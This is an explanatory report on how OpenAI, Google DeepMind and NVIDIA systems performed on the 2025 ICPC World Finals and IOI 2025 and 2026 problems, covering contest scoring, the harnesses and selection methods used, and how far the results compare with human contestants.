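# AI at the 2025 ICPC World Finals and IOI 2025: what OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved, and under what conditions

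## How the two contests work and how they are scored

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) are the two best-known student contests in algorithmic programming. University students enter ICPC in teams of three, while school students enter IOI individually. At either event, contestants have a few hours to write programs that solve problems they have never seen. In August and September 2025, AI systems attempted the problems from both contests and reached gold-medal level, meaning that their scores would have earned a human contestant or team a gold medal, though the systems themselves received none.

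Each problem in these contests is a short text that describes an input (a road map, say, or a list of numbers), states how large that input can get, and asks for a program that computes a particular answer. The contestant sends a program, known as a submission, to the judging system, which runs it on tests that the contestant cannot see. Each problem also limits running time and memory. A program that would eventually find the right answer is often easy to write, so much of the difficulty is in finding a method that meets the time limit even when the input has a million entries.

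### The ICPC World Finals

ICPC grew out of a 1970 contest and held its first championship round in 1977. Teams now qualify through regional contests, and a university can send only one team to the World Finals. The 2025 final took place in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September. The 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems.

The official ICPC rules give each team one computer, so while one student types, the other two usually think on paper. Contestants may talk only to teammates and contest staff, and may not bring computers, calculators or other electronic devices. The team's computer has no internet connection. ICPC's *Programming Environment* for the 2026 final, which the organisers adapted from the Baku description, says they also disable the AI tools in code editors and supply documentation for the Java and C++ libraries.

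ICPC lets each team bring three copies of a Team Reference Document, one for each student, plus an unannotated language dictionary per person, and bans all other printed material. The reference document is usually limited to 25 single-sided pages. ICPC's *Team Reference Document* (2024) gives this limit for the North America Championship, whose rules on the document are similar to those of the World Finals. NWERC (2025), the regional contest for north-western Europe, follows the World Finals' rules and has the same limit. Teams typically fill the pages with ready-made code for standard algorithms. They cannot open the document on the computer, so they have to type in any code they need.

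ICPC gives no partial credit. A team solves a problem only when one of its submissions passes every hidden test. When a submission fails, the judge returns one of four labels: compilation error, run-time error, time-limit exceeded or wrong answer. In ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), "wrong answer" covers both incorrect output and output in the wrong format, so a team that receives it can't be sure which mistake it made. The team does not learn which test its program failed or what the input was. Towards the end of the contest, the judges may stop announcing accepted submissions to keep the final result secret, but they still report rejections.

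### Penalty time and the 2025 standings

All problems are worth the same, and the team that solves the most wins. Ties are common, and ICPC breaks them by penalty time, which it computes as follows:

penalty time = Σ (tᵢ + 20 × rᵢ)

The sum runs over the problems that the team solved. Here tᵢ is the number of minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission for problem i, and rᵢ is the number of earlier rejected submissions to that problem. For example, if the judge accepts a team's program at minute 50 after rejecting two earlier attempts, that problem adds 50 + 2 × 20 = 90 minutes to the team's total. Compilation errors add nothing, and neither do rejected submissions to a problem that the team never solves.

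The formula also rewards solving easy problems first. A team that solves a ten-minute problem and then a sixty-minute one gets them accepted at minutes 10 and 70, for a total of 80. In the opposite order, the times are 60 and 70, for a total of 130.

The top four teams received gold medals in 2025, the next four silver and the next four bronze. The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) begins like this:

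| Place | University | Problems solved | Rejected submissions to solved problems | Penalty time (minutes) | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 10 | 1,478 | Gold |
| 2 | University of Tokyo | 10 | 1 | 1,116 | Gold |
| 3 | Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 7 | 1,425 | Gold |
| 4 | Tsinghua University | 9 | 4 | 865 | Gold |
| 5 | Peking University | 9 | 1 | 887 | Silver |

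St. Petersburg had the highest penalty time of these five teams and still won, because teams are ranked first by the number of problems solved. It solved Problem G on its third attempt at minute 298, two minutes before the end. Without that problem, it would have had ten solved and 1,140 penalty minutes, and Tokyo would have won by 24 minutes.

Penalty time mattered most in deciding the last gold medal. Fourteen teams, in places 4 to 17, solved nine problems each, with penalty times from 865 to 1,331 minutes. Tsinghua beat Peking to the last gold by 22 minutes, little more than the penalty for one rejected submission. Nine solved problems could therefore earn a gold medal or no medal in Baku, depending on speed and accuracy. Ten would have secured gold at any penalty time, since only three teams solved ten or more.

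The problems varied widely in difficulty. Of the 139 teams, 138 solved Problem D and 138 solved Problem L, which one team finished in six minutes. Eight teams solved Problem B. Only St. Petersburg and the National University of Singapore solved Problem G. No team solved Problem C, and teams submitted only four attempts at it in five hours.

### The International Olympiad in Informatics

IOI 2025 took place in Sucre, Bolivia, from 27 July to 3 August, with 330 contestants from 84 countries. Each contestant works alone. The official rules (IOI, 2025) set two competition days, each with three problems and five hours to solve them. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, for a total of 600. Contestants write in C++ and may not bring books, notes, calculators or watches. They can read the documentation the organisers provide on the machine, but they have no equivalent of the ICPC team's 25 pages.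 They may not use the internet, and even a single "ping" command to another machine can lead to disqualification.

The main difference from ICPC is that IOI gives partial credit. The organisers divide each problem into subtasks, each with its own input limits and points. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports that the 2025 problems had between 2 and 12 subtasks each. A submission's score on a subtask is its score on the worst test, so failing one test normally means earning no points for that subtask from that submission. IOI then adds up the contestant's best score on each subtask across all submissions.

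In the rules' worked example, a contestant's first program earns 30 points on one subtask and 10 on another, and the second program earns 0 and 40. The final score is 30 + 40 = 70, although neither program earns more than 40. A contestant can therefore write separate programs for separate subtasks without ever combining them into one that solves every subtask.

An IOI contestant may make up to 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute until the last 15 minutes. Failed attempts and later submissions do not lower the score. Contestants also get more feedback than at ICPC. After every submission, they see a score for each subtask and, where the program fell short, the number identifying one failed test and the type of failure. IOI considers it cheating to extract the hidden test data from this feedback and then submit a program that works mainly on those tests.

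IOI lists 28 gold medals for 2025, with a minimum score of 438.30 out of 600. Another 55 contestants received silver, from 338.01 points, and 82 received bronze, from 252.00. IOI sets these thresholds from the final distribution of scores, and gold goes to roughly the top twelfth of contestants. Gold was scarcer at the ICPC World Finals, where 4 of 139 teams (about 3%) won it. The two fields are too different for this comparison to show which medal is harder to win.

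The IOI threshold is 73% of the points. A contestant could reach it with four perfect solutions and 38.3 points from the easier subtasks of the other two problems, or in many other ways, some with no perfect solution.

### What a slow but correct program earns

An invented problem makes the difference between the two scoring systems concrete. A shop has recorded its profit or loss on each of n days. The program must find the run of consecutive days with the largest total. Suppose the time limit is one second and the problem has three subtasks:

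| Subtask | Largest n | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 30 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 50 |

The most obvious program tries every possible run of days and adds up each one from scratch. For n days, that takes about n³/6 additions. A modern computer does the 1.3 million additions for 200 days almost instantly. But 5,000 days take about 21 billion, far too many for one second, so the program earns 20 points.

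For each possible first day of the run, a better program extends the run one day at a time and keeps a running total. This takes about n²/2 additions, or 12.5 million for 5,000 days, which is fast enough for the second subtask, so the program earns 50 points. A million days would take 500 billion additions, or more than eight minutes at a billion additions a second.

Full marks require noticing that the best run ending today is either today alone or the best run ending yesterday plus today, whichever has the larger total. The program can therefore go through the days once, updating that total and keeping the largest one so far. It takes about a million steps for a million days and earns all 100 points.

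At IOI, a contestant who never had that idea would still get half the points. At ICPC, the tests would include full-size inputs, so the running-total program would exceed the time limit and earn nothing, just like a program that gave wrong answers. If the team later solved the problem with the fast method, the slow attempt would add 20 minutes to its penalty time.

### Terms for the AI systems

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Programming suits this method well because a computer can check the result. For example, in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) ran each program that their model wrote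 and gave it a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise.

Test-time compute is the computing power used to solve a problem, as opposed to training the model. It can be used for one long chain of reasoning or for many separate attempts. Samadi and colleagues cite AlphaCode 2, a Google DeepMind system, as an early example of the second approach. The system generated over a million candidate programs per problem and picked ten to submit.

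A harness is the software around a model that runs copies of it, tests their programs and chooses what to submit. The harness that Samadi and colleagues built runs the candidate programs on test inputs the model generates, groups programs that give identical outputs, and has the model compare programs from different groups to decide which to submit first. A contest score of this kind therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and the same model can do better or worse with a different harness or a different amount of test-time compute.

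Samadi and colleagues used open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of such models, so outsiders can repeat the experiment, which they could not do with a company's private model.

At IOI, a harness can make up to 50 submissions per problem without losing points, and the subtask scores show where a program still falls short. ICPC has no such cap, but each rejected submission adds a 20-minute penalty if the problem is eventually solved, and the verdict gives little information about what went wrong. Ficek and colleagues used a harness that feeds the judge's response back to the model for another round of attempts. Their systems stopped improving sooner on the ICPC problems than on the IOI ones, and the researchers suspect that pass-or-fail feedback is the reason.

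## OpenAI at IOI 2025, and how open-weight models repeated the result

OpenAI's system scored 533.29 out of 600 on the IOI 2025 problems, 95 points above the gold threshold. Five of the 330 human contestants scored higher, so it would have placed sixth. It outperformed every other AI entrant, according to OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. It competed in an online track for AI and, like the students, had five hours a day and 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI said the system had no internet access and only a basic terminal for running commands and testing code.

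Samadi and colleagues list the scores by problem. The table also includes GenCluster, the system they later built around an open-weight model.

| Problem | Best student | OpenAI | GenCluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Triple Peaks | 100 | 75.29 | 87.66 |
| World Map | 100 | 93 | 72 |
| Festival | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Migrations | 91.23 | 65 | 22.09 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 100 | 100 | 83 |
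| Total | 591.23 | 533.29 | 446.75 |

More than half of the points that OpenAI missed were on Migrations, the only problem on which the best student also lost any.

### What the organisers checked

The AI track was an experiment, and IOI (2025) settled its terms only during the event, in meetings of its International Committee. Staff at the contest site would check on-site entrants for internet access and human help. Online entrants, including OpenAI, were only on an honour system, and had to state publicly that nobody had verified or supervised their run for human involvement. IOI's technical committee gave AI entrants an interface to the judging system, but such an interface can only score programs, not show who wrote them, so the claim that no person helped depends on OpenAI's word.

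It is also unclear how many companies OpenAI beat. The International Committee heard that one company was competing on site and two remotely, with the remote ones starting an hour into each contest day. According to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025), the president told the assembly of national delegations a few days later that there were four remote companies. On that count, OpenAI finished ahead of four others.

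AI companies paid to take part, and IOI's treasurer called the sums substantial but kept them confidential. OpenAI was also one of the olympiad's new sponsors that year. Several delegations complained that nobody had told them about the AI track in advance. IOI made the companies wait a week after the closing ceremony before announcing results, to keep attention on the students.

Delegates later voted 32 to 1 in a straw poll for holding AI competitions in future, with a strong push to make them on-site only. IOI's scientific committee recommended that IOI officially accept only on-site results, to rule out human intervention and leaks of the problems.

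### From o1-ioi to general-purpose models

OpenAI's 2025 system combined several general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained specifically for the IOI. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the best of them was the model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier that summer. The team used it unmodified. According to The Decoder, the harness was minimal, with another model and a basic heuristic choosing which programs to submit.

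A year earlier, OpenAI had relied on much more contest-specific work. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, the company's entry for IOI 2024. OpenAI gave o1, its first reasoning model, more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and also trained it to write programs in the format the IOI requires.

The harness for o1-ioi split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. The harness ran the programs on 256 test inputs and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups with a formula that combined a learned estimate of each program's quality with penalties for failed tests. OpenAI tuned the formula's weights by simulating submissions to problems from earlier olympiads.

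In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Gold required about 360. Fifty random submissions per problem from the same pool would have averaged 156 points, so the selection method added 57. When the researchers relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold. The model had therefore written programs good enough for gold, but the selection method had not chosen them.

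OpenAI then tried a later model, o3, on the same problems. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. With this simple rule, o3 scored 395.64 points. It often checked its work by writing a slow, simple program and comparing the output with that of its faster solution. This behaviour emerged during reinforcement learning and was not built into a harness. OpenAI ran the test after the contest, but the problems were newer than the model's training data.

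The 2025 entry continued this move from special-purpose harnesses to stronger models. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used or the details of its selection method, so it is hard to judge how far the move went. Even a light harness can choose from a huge number of programs. NVIDIA did publish the methods behind two systems, which show how generating and selecting programs can produce a gold-level score.

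### GenCluster: choosing 50 programs from thousands

Samadi and colleagues released GenCluster in October 2025. They first tested four open-weight models with no limit on submissions. Only gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI itself had released, could reach the gold threshold with 5,000 programs per subtask. They then used GenCluster to bring that model within the 50-submission limit. It works in four steps:

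1. The model writes 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in total. Each prompt describes one subtask and leaves out the others. The harness discards programs that do not compile.
2. The model writes 100 programs that generate test inputs, plus 100 that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The harness keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it, and continues until it has 100 inputs. It runs every candidate program on them and groups the programs whose outputs all match.
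3. From each group, the harness takes the program that the model reasoned about for longest. This program plays ten matches against randomly chosen representatives of other groups. In each match, the model reads both programs and picks the one it judges better. The harness ranks the groups by number of wins.
4. The harness submits up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest. It takes one program at a time from each group in ranked order. Once a submission earns full points on a subtask, it moves on to the next.

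Grouping stops the harness from using many submissions on programs that make the same mistake. It can't identify the correct group, because the harness has test inputs but not the correct outputs. The harness uses the tournament to choose among the groups.

The full method scored 446.75, while choosing at random from the same pool scored 300.10. Submitting from the largest groups first did no better than random choice, scoring 299.87. On hard subtasks the model rarely writes a correct program, so the most common output is often wrong. When the harness picked each group's representative for the tournament at random, the full method's score fell to 406.49.

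The size of the pool also made a large difference. With 50 programs per subtask instead of 5,000, GenCluster scored 332.27, which would have missed even a silver medal. The larger pool added 114 points but required a lot of computation. Writing the full set of programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and the tournament took about the same number again.

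The ranking was still imperfect. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the top 50 groups, but the 50 submissions have to cover a whole problem. If the harness divides them evenly, a problem with 12 subtasks gets only about four attempts per subtask.

GenCluster's score would have placed it 26th among the students. It finished 87 points behind OpenAI, and half of that gap came from one problem, Migrations. It cleared the gold threshold by only 8.45 points, and the researchers ran the 5,000-program version once, so a second run could have fallen short of gold.

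### GenCorrect: using the judge's scores

GenCluster uses the judge's response mainly to decide when to stop working on a subtask. Ficek and colleagues, whose team overlaps with GenCluster's, went further in GenCorrect (September 2026) by returning the judge's scores to the model. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem and GenCorrect submits ten, for a total of 50 submissions per problem.

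The harness chooses the ten for variety. It starts with one program and repeatedly adds the candidate c with the largest value of

min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)]

Here C is the set of programs chosen so far, and sim(c, z) measures how similar the code of programs c and z is. Each new choice is the program that least resembles its closest match in the set. The harness then assigns every remaining program to the choice it most resembles, which gives ten groups. It picks one program from each group to submit, using simple signs of quality such as whether the code compiles and looks complete.

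After each round, the harness updates its record of the best score on each subtask:

Aᵣ(t) = max(Aᵣ₋₁(t), best score on subtask t in round r)

Before the next round, the model receives this record along with several earlier programs and their scores. It is instructed to choose one subtask that still has points available and write a program for it. Suppose that, in the shop problem described earlier, the first round earned all the points on the first two subtasks and none on the third. The model would then work on the third, and could borrow ideas from the slower programs or start from scratch.

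GenCorrect generates at most 6,000 programs for the six problems, about a thirtieth of GenCluster's total. The researchers attribute much of this reduction to giving the model the whole problem and letting it choose which subtask to attempt.

They also trained two NVIDIA models for contest programming. They collected 22,000 problems and trained the models on worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model. The larger model, Ultra-CC, averaged 304 points on IOI 2025 with a single attempt. With GenCorrect, it averaged 344 after the first round, passed the gold threshold after the third and reached 502 after the fifth. The smaller model, Nano-CC, uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Training raised its single-attempt score from 130 to 291, and with GenCorrect it scored 468.

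Feedback largely made up for the limit on submissions. If Ultra-CC could submit all 200 programs from one batch, it would score 505, only three points more than GenCorrect achieved with 50 submissions. The harness still added almost 200 points for NVIDIA's weaker models, although Brown had suggested in 2025 that within a year OpenAI's model might outperform any harness its team could devise.

Two differences from OpenAI's run limit what can be concluded from the score of 502. OpenAI reported using general-purpose models, whereas Ultra-CC was specially trained for programming contests. NVIDIA also ran its test a year after the problems became public. The researchers removed the IOI 2025 problems from the data they added, but the models they started from were newer than the contest and could already have been trained on the problems.

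Other open-weight models have reached gold-medal level on IOI problems. Ficek and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose developers reported gold-level results on both IOI 2025 and ICPC 2025, and Nemotron-Cascade 2, another NVIDIA model with 3 billion active parameters.

### IOI 2026

NVIDIA ran a new version of its system during the next olympiad, held in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, in August 2026. The problems were not yet public, so no model could have seen them before. The system was not an official entrant, and IOI did not supervise the run. IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) show that the president wanted a more formal AI competition that year. The International Committee had not yet agreed to one, but it set up a working group to plan it.

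NVIDIA's researchers adapted Ultra-CC for the event and tested their choices on IOI 2025. They trained it on solutions from GLM-5.2, a model that had scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on those problems. They also stored its parameters at lower numerical precision, which made it produce text 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-attempt score on IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points. They accepted the lower score because the model had to make so many attempts in five hours.

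The first four rounds followed the usual GenCorrect method. For the fifth, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, and the harness ran them on generated tests to choose the last ten submissions. The system used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips at once. It had no internet access and kept to the students' time and submission limits.

It scored 535.4 points, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the 498.27 scored by the best student, Xu Qiwen of China. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) gives the same score for Xu. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier case in which an AI system outscored the best human on an IOI problem set.

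OpenAI had earned almost the same number of points in 2025 and placed sixth. Student scores were much lower in 2026, with the gold threshold falling by 77 points and the top score by 93. The two AI totals are therefore weak evidence of which system was stronger.

After the contest, the researchers ran the standard five-round method on the same problems five times. It averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The average was above the best student's score, but the lowest run was three points below it. The live score falls inside this range, so one live run isn't enough to tell how much the changes to the final round helped.

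*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), from a separate group, tested a different approach on the 2026 problems, in which AI judges review a program and guide its revision. The expected score rose from 240.49 before revision to 356.91 after one round and 385.46 after four. On QOJ, an online judging site, the selected programs scored 390.20 points, enough for gold but 108 fewer than the best student. They earned full marks on Tiling Game and Magic City, but only about 35 points each on Ball Machine and Classroom Game.

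## OpenAI and Gemini at the ICPC World Finals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran their systems on the 12 ICPC World Finals problems on the day of the final. OpenAI's system solved all 12, one more than the student champions from St. Petersburg State University. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten.

### How OpenAI's system worked

OpenAI used GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an unreleased experimental reasoning model. Both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the company trained neither model specifically for the ICPC and used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever".

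OpenAI still needed some kind of harness to run the models, so Rohaninejad probably meant that the company had built no contest-specific selection method like the one for o1-ioi. A general-purpose model chose which solutions to submit.

The judge accepted the first submission from OpenAI's system on 11 of the 12 problems, and GPT-5 wrote all 11 of those programs. St. Petersburg solved eleven problems, four of them on the first submission. The University of Tokyo solved ten, including nine on the first submission.

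*How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders* (Crouse, 2025), which draws on an interview with OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky, reports that both models made multiple attempts. The experimental model could therefore compare several programs before submitting one, and a correct first submission may not have been the first program it wrote. Crouse does not give the number of attempts, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5 would solve these problems with a single answer.

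In a thread started by jonathanirvings on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, one user was suspicious because OpenAI's system had solved Problem C, which no student team solved, before Problem L, one of the two easiest. Another suggested that OpenAI had run a separate copy of the system on each problem, which would also explain why the submission times were so close together. If so, the system didn't need to start with the easy problems, unlike a student team sharing one computer.

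### Problem G and the ninth submission

GPT-5 failed on one problem, G (*Lava Moat*), which the experimental model solved. The judge accepted the program on the system's ninth submission. Crouse's account of the interview seems to differ, because in it the experimental model succeeded on its second attempt.

The two accounts are compatible if they count different things. Rohaninejad counted submissions by the whole system, while El-Kishky may have counted only the experimental model's attempts. For example, the judge could have rejected seven programs by GPT-5 and one by the experimental model before accepting that model's second. An "attempt" could also mean a long session of reasoning that led to several submissions. Neither account gives enough detail to decide between these explanations. Either way, the eight rejections would have added 160 minutes to a student team's penalty time.

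ICPC's scoreboard shows that seven student teams submitted programs for Problem G. Besides St. Petersburg, only the National University of Singapore solved it, with its first submission, at minute 270. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign made 16 unsuccessful submissions, and UNSW Sydney made eight.

Problem C was the only problem that no human team solved. St. Petersburg, the champions, solved all the others, including G. GPT-5 solved C on the first submission, which put OpenAI one problem ahead of St. Petersburg.

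### How Gemini's system worked

Google DeepMind used several agents, which were copies of the model that could run commands on a computer. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) explain that each agent proposed its own solution and used a terminal to run and test the code. The agents then revised their solutions based on all the agents' attempts so far.

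GenCluster, NVIDIA's system for the IOI, also produced many programs for each problem, but its harness only selected among the finished ones. Before submitting anything, Gemini's agents could combine ideas from different attempts or learn from another agent's failed test. Lin and Cheng do not say how many agents worked on each problem.

Google DeepMind had also trained the model by reinforcement learning on very difficult programming problems, using feedback on the results. Lin and Cheng report that a similar version reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 finals in internal tests. Those problems were already public, so the live 2025 run is stronger evidence of how well the model could solve new ones.

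Gemini started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, but none after that. No student team had solved more than four problems by minute 45. The two problems Gemini missed were most likely B (*Blackboard Game*) and G, which were the hardest for the students after C.

### How Gemini solved Problem C

In Problem C, *Bride of Pipe Stream*, a factory sends liquid downhill through a network of stations, ducts and reservoirs. A station can divide its liquid among its outgoing ducts in any proportion. Each duct delivers fixed percentages of its liquid to lower stations and reservoirs, and may lose some on the way. The task is to fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible, which means maximising the flow into whichever reservoir receives the least.

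A network can have up to 10,000 stations and 20,000 ducts, but no more than three reservoirs. There are infinitely many ways to divide the liquid, so a program can't try them all. Lin and Cheng outline Gemini's method. The online solution archive *ICPC 2025* contains a very similar method with a proof.

One of the contest's two sample networks is small enough to solve by hand. It has one station, two reservoirs (A and B) and three ducts:

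- Duct 1 delivers 50% of its liquid to A and loses the rest.
- Duct 2 delivers 50% of its liquid to B and loses the rest.
- Duct 3 delivers 40% of its liquid to A and 60% to B.

Suppose the station receives 100 litres. If it sends everything through duct 3, A gets 40 litres and B gets 60, so the lower amount is 40. Sending some of the liquid through duct 1 instead would give A more and B less, so the problem is to decide how much to divert.

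**Priority values.** Gemini's method first replaces this question with an easier one. It gives each reservoir a priority, with the priorities adding up to 1, and looks for the largest weighted total:

(priority of A × litres in A) + (priority of B × litres in B)

Once the priorities are fixed, each duct has a fixed value per litre. The station can therefore get the largest total by sending everything through the most valuable duct. The table shows the weighted total from sending all 100 litres through each duct:

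| Priority of A | Priority of B | Duct 1 | Duct 2 | Duct 3 | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 6/7 | 1/7 | 42.9 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 50 |

**Dynamic programming.** In a larger network, some ducts lead to other stations, so their value depends on what happens further down. Dynamic programming handles this by solving the smaller problems first and storing the answers. The program starts at the lowest station and works upwards, calculating the value of a litre at each station i:

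Hᵢ = max over ducts d leaving i of [Σⱼ λⱼ a(d, j) + Σₖ b(d, k) Hₖ]

Here λⱼ is the priority of reservoir j, a(d, j) is the share of duct d's liquid that goes directly to that reservoir, and b(d, k) is the share that goes to lower station k. The program has already computed Hₖ because it processes the lower stations first.

For example, suppose the small network had a fourth duct that delivered 80% of its liquid to a lower station, whose only outgoing duct was a copy of duct 3. With equal priorities, a litre at the lower station would be worth 0.5, so a litre in the fourth duct would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Duct 3 would still be the better choice at the upper station, at 0.5 per litre.

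**The minimax theorem**

A weighted average of two amounts can't be less than the smaller amount. So for any priorities, the largest weighted total is at least as high as the answer to the original problem. Each row of the table therefore gives an upper limit on that answer: 60, 50, 42.9 and 50 litres.

The minimax theorem guarantees that the lowest of these limits, over all possible priorities, is exactly the answer:

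max over flows x of (min over j of xⱼ) = min over priorities λ of (max over flows x of Σⱼ λⱼ xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the amount that reaches reservoir j. The theorem applies because the stations can also produce any mixture of two possible flows.

In the small network, the lowest limit is 3/7 of the liquid, or about 42.857 litres, when A has priority 6/7. Ducts 1 and 3 are equally valuable at that priority. The station can give each reservoir this amount by sending 2/7 of the liquid through duct 1 and 5/7 through duct 3. The program only has to output the amount, not the split that produces it.

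The program uses a nested ternary search to find the best priorities. The largest weighted total forms a bowl-shaped curve as the priorities change, so its lowest point is easy to find. Ternary search compares the curve's height at two points that divide the range into thirds, then discards the outer third next to the higher point.

In the example, the largest total is 53.3 when A has priority 1/3 and 46.7 when it has priority 2/3. The lowest point therefore can't lie between 0 and 1/3. The program discards that part and repeats the process on the rest, narrowing the range around 6/7.

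With three reservoirs, the program can choose two priorities freely, and the third is whatever remains. It runs one ternary search inside another, finding the best value of the second priority for each value of the first that it tries. Fifty rounds per search give enough precision, and each round takes two evaluations, so the nested search makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 passes through the network. For the largest networks, this is about two billion simple steps, which is feasible within the 12-second limit.

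Gemini solved the problem within half an hour.

### Where the systems would have placed

OpenAI's system would have placed first among the student teams, since 12 solved problems beat 11 whatever the penalty time.

Gemini's place depends on penalty time, because the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University also solved ten problems. Lin and Cheng put Gemini second, with a total of 677 minutes. They do not say whether that total includes penalties for rejected submissions or the ten-minute late start.

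A commenter in the Codeforces thread reported that Gemini made 17 submissions for its ten solved problems. Its seven rejections would add 7 × 20 = 140 minutes. Measuring all ten solution times from the students' start would add another 100. If the published total includes neither, the adjusted total is:

677 + 140 + 100 = 917 minutes

This is still 199 minutes less than Tokyo's 1,116, so Gemini keeps second place. It would have needed ten more rejected submissions to fall behind Tokyo.

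The true total was probably below 917. Gemini solved C within 30 minutes, seven other problems within 45 and the last two within 180. Without penalties or the late start, the total could be at most 30 + 7 × 45 + 2 × 180 = 705 minutes. To reach the published 677, Gemini would have had to solve nearly every problem close to these limits, so that figure probably already includes the penalties, the late start or both.

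Second place is Gemini's position against the students alone. In a table that also included OpenAI, it would have been third.

### An earlier perfect score

In 2015, a team from ITMO University in St. Petersburg solved all 13 problems at the World Finals in Marrakech, so OpenAI's perfect score was not the first. An online news article, *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*, wrongly presents it as something no human team had ever achieved.

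ITMO University names the three students as Gennadii Korotkevich, Artem Vasilyev and Boris Minaev, and says they were the first team to solve a full set. *St. Petersburg National Research University ITMO Wins 2015 ACM-ICPC World Finals*, in Communications of the ACM, also reports that they were the first to solve all 13 problems. The problems change every year, so the two scores do not show whether ITMO's team or OpenAI's system performed better.

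### Ten problems with an open-weight model

By March 2026, a small open-weight model had matched Gemini's count of ten problems, solving all except B and G. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this NVIDIA model, which has 30 billion parameters in total, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. It wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem. After initial filtering, the researchers submitted programs to an online judge that had the official tests.

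It needed many more submissions than the two company systems. Eight problems took at most 100 submissions each, and problems A and I took more than 100 each. Yang and colleagues do not give an exact total, but these figures imply between 210 and 2,800 for the ten solved problems. OpenAI made 20 submissions for its 12 problems, and the 139 student teams made 1,877 in total.

Yang and colleagues say the result is equivalent to fourth place and a gold medal. Under ICPC's rules, the rejected submissions to A and I alone would add at least 4,000 penalty minutes. That would put the model behind Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong, but still ahead of every team that solved nine problems. This assumes the model could have made all its submissions within five hours. The problems had also been public for six months, so the model may have seen them in training.

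The model struggled with different problems than the students did. It needed more than 100 submissions for Problem I (*Slot Machine*), which 135 of the 139 teams solved, usually on their first or second try. Yet it solved Problem C within 100 submissions. El-Kishky had noticed something similar at the 2025 final, where some problems that were hard for people were easier for AI, and vice versa.

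## How far the comparison with human contestants holds

The students and the two AI systems had the same 12 problems and the same five-hour limit. Most of their other working conditions differed:

| Condition | Students | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Contest hall in Baku | On site, in a separate AI track | Remote |
| Start | Official start | Exact time not published | Ten minutes after the students |
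| Time limit | Five hours | Five hours | Five hours |
| Hardware | One workstation per team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Parallel work | Three people sharing a keyboard | Two models, several attempts per problem | Several agents per problem |
| Reference material | 25 printed pages, a language dictionary, library documentation | What the models retained from training | What the model retained from training |
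| Running code | On the team's workstation | In an isolated environment (a sandbox) | In terminals |
| Internet | None | None | Not stated |
| Penalties | 20 minutes per rejected submission to a solved problem | No penalty time published | 677 minutes published, possibly without penalties |

The entries for OpenAI's sandbox and internet access come from a statement by El-Kishky, reported in Willison (2025). Google DeepMind says Gemini followed ICPC rules, which would rule out the internet, but its announcement does not mention internet access.

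OpenAI said its system competed under the same conditions as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The company's statement, which VentureBeat (2025) reproduces, supports this for the problem text, the deadline and the judging. OpenAI received the same PDF as the teams and sent its programs to the Local Judge, the contest's judging system in Baku.

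ICPC announced that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", according to users quoting the announcement in a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings. OpenAI worked through a special AI test environment that ICPC had added to the Local Judge. One user suspected that OpenAI had arranged better conditions than Google, whose remote run looked more like the students' contest. Neither company has disclosed what hardware it used, so outsiders cannot tell which had the advantage.

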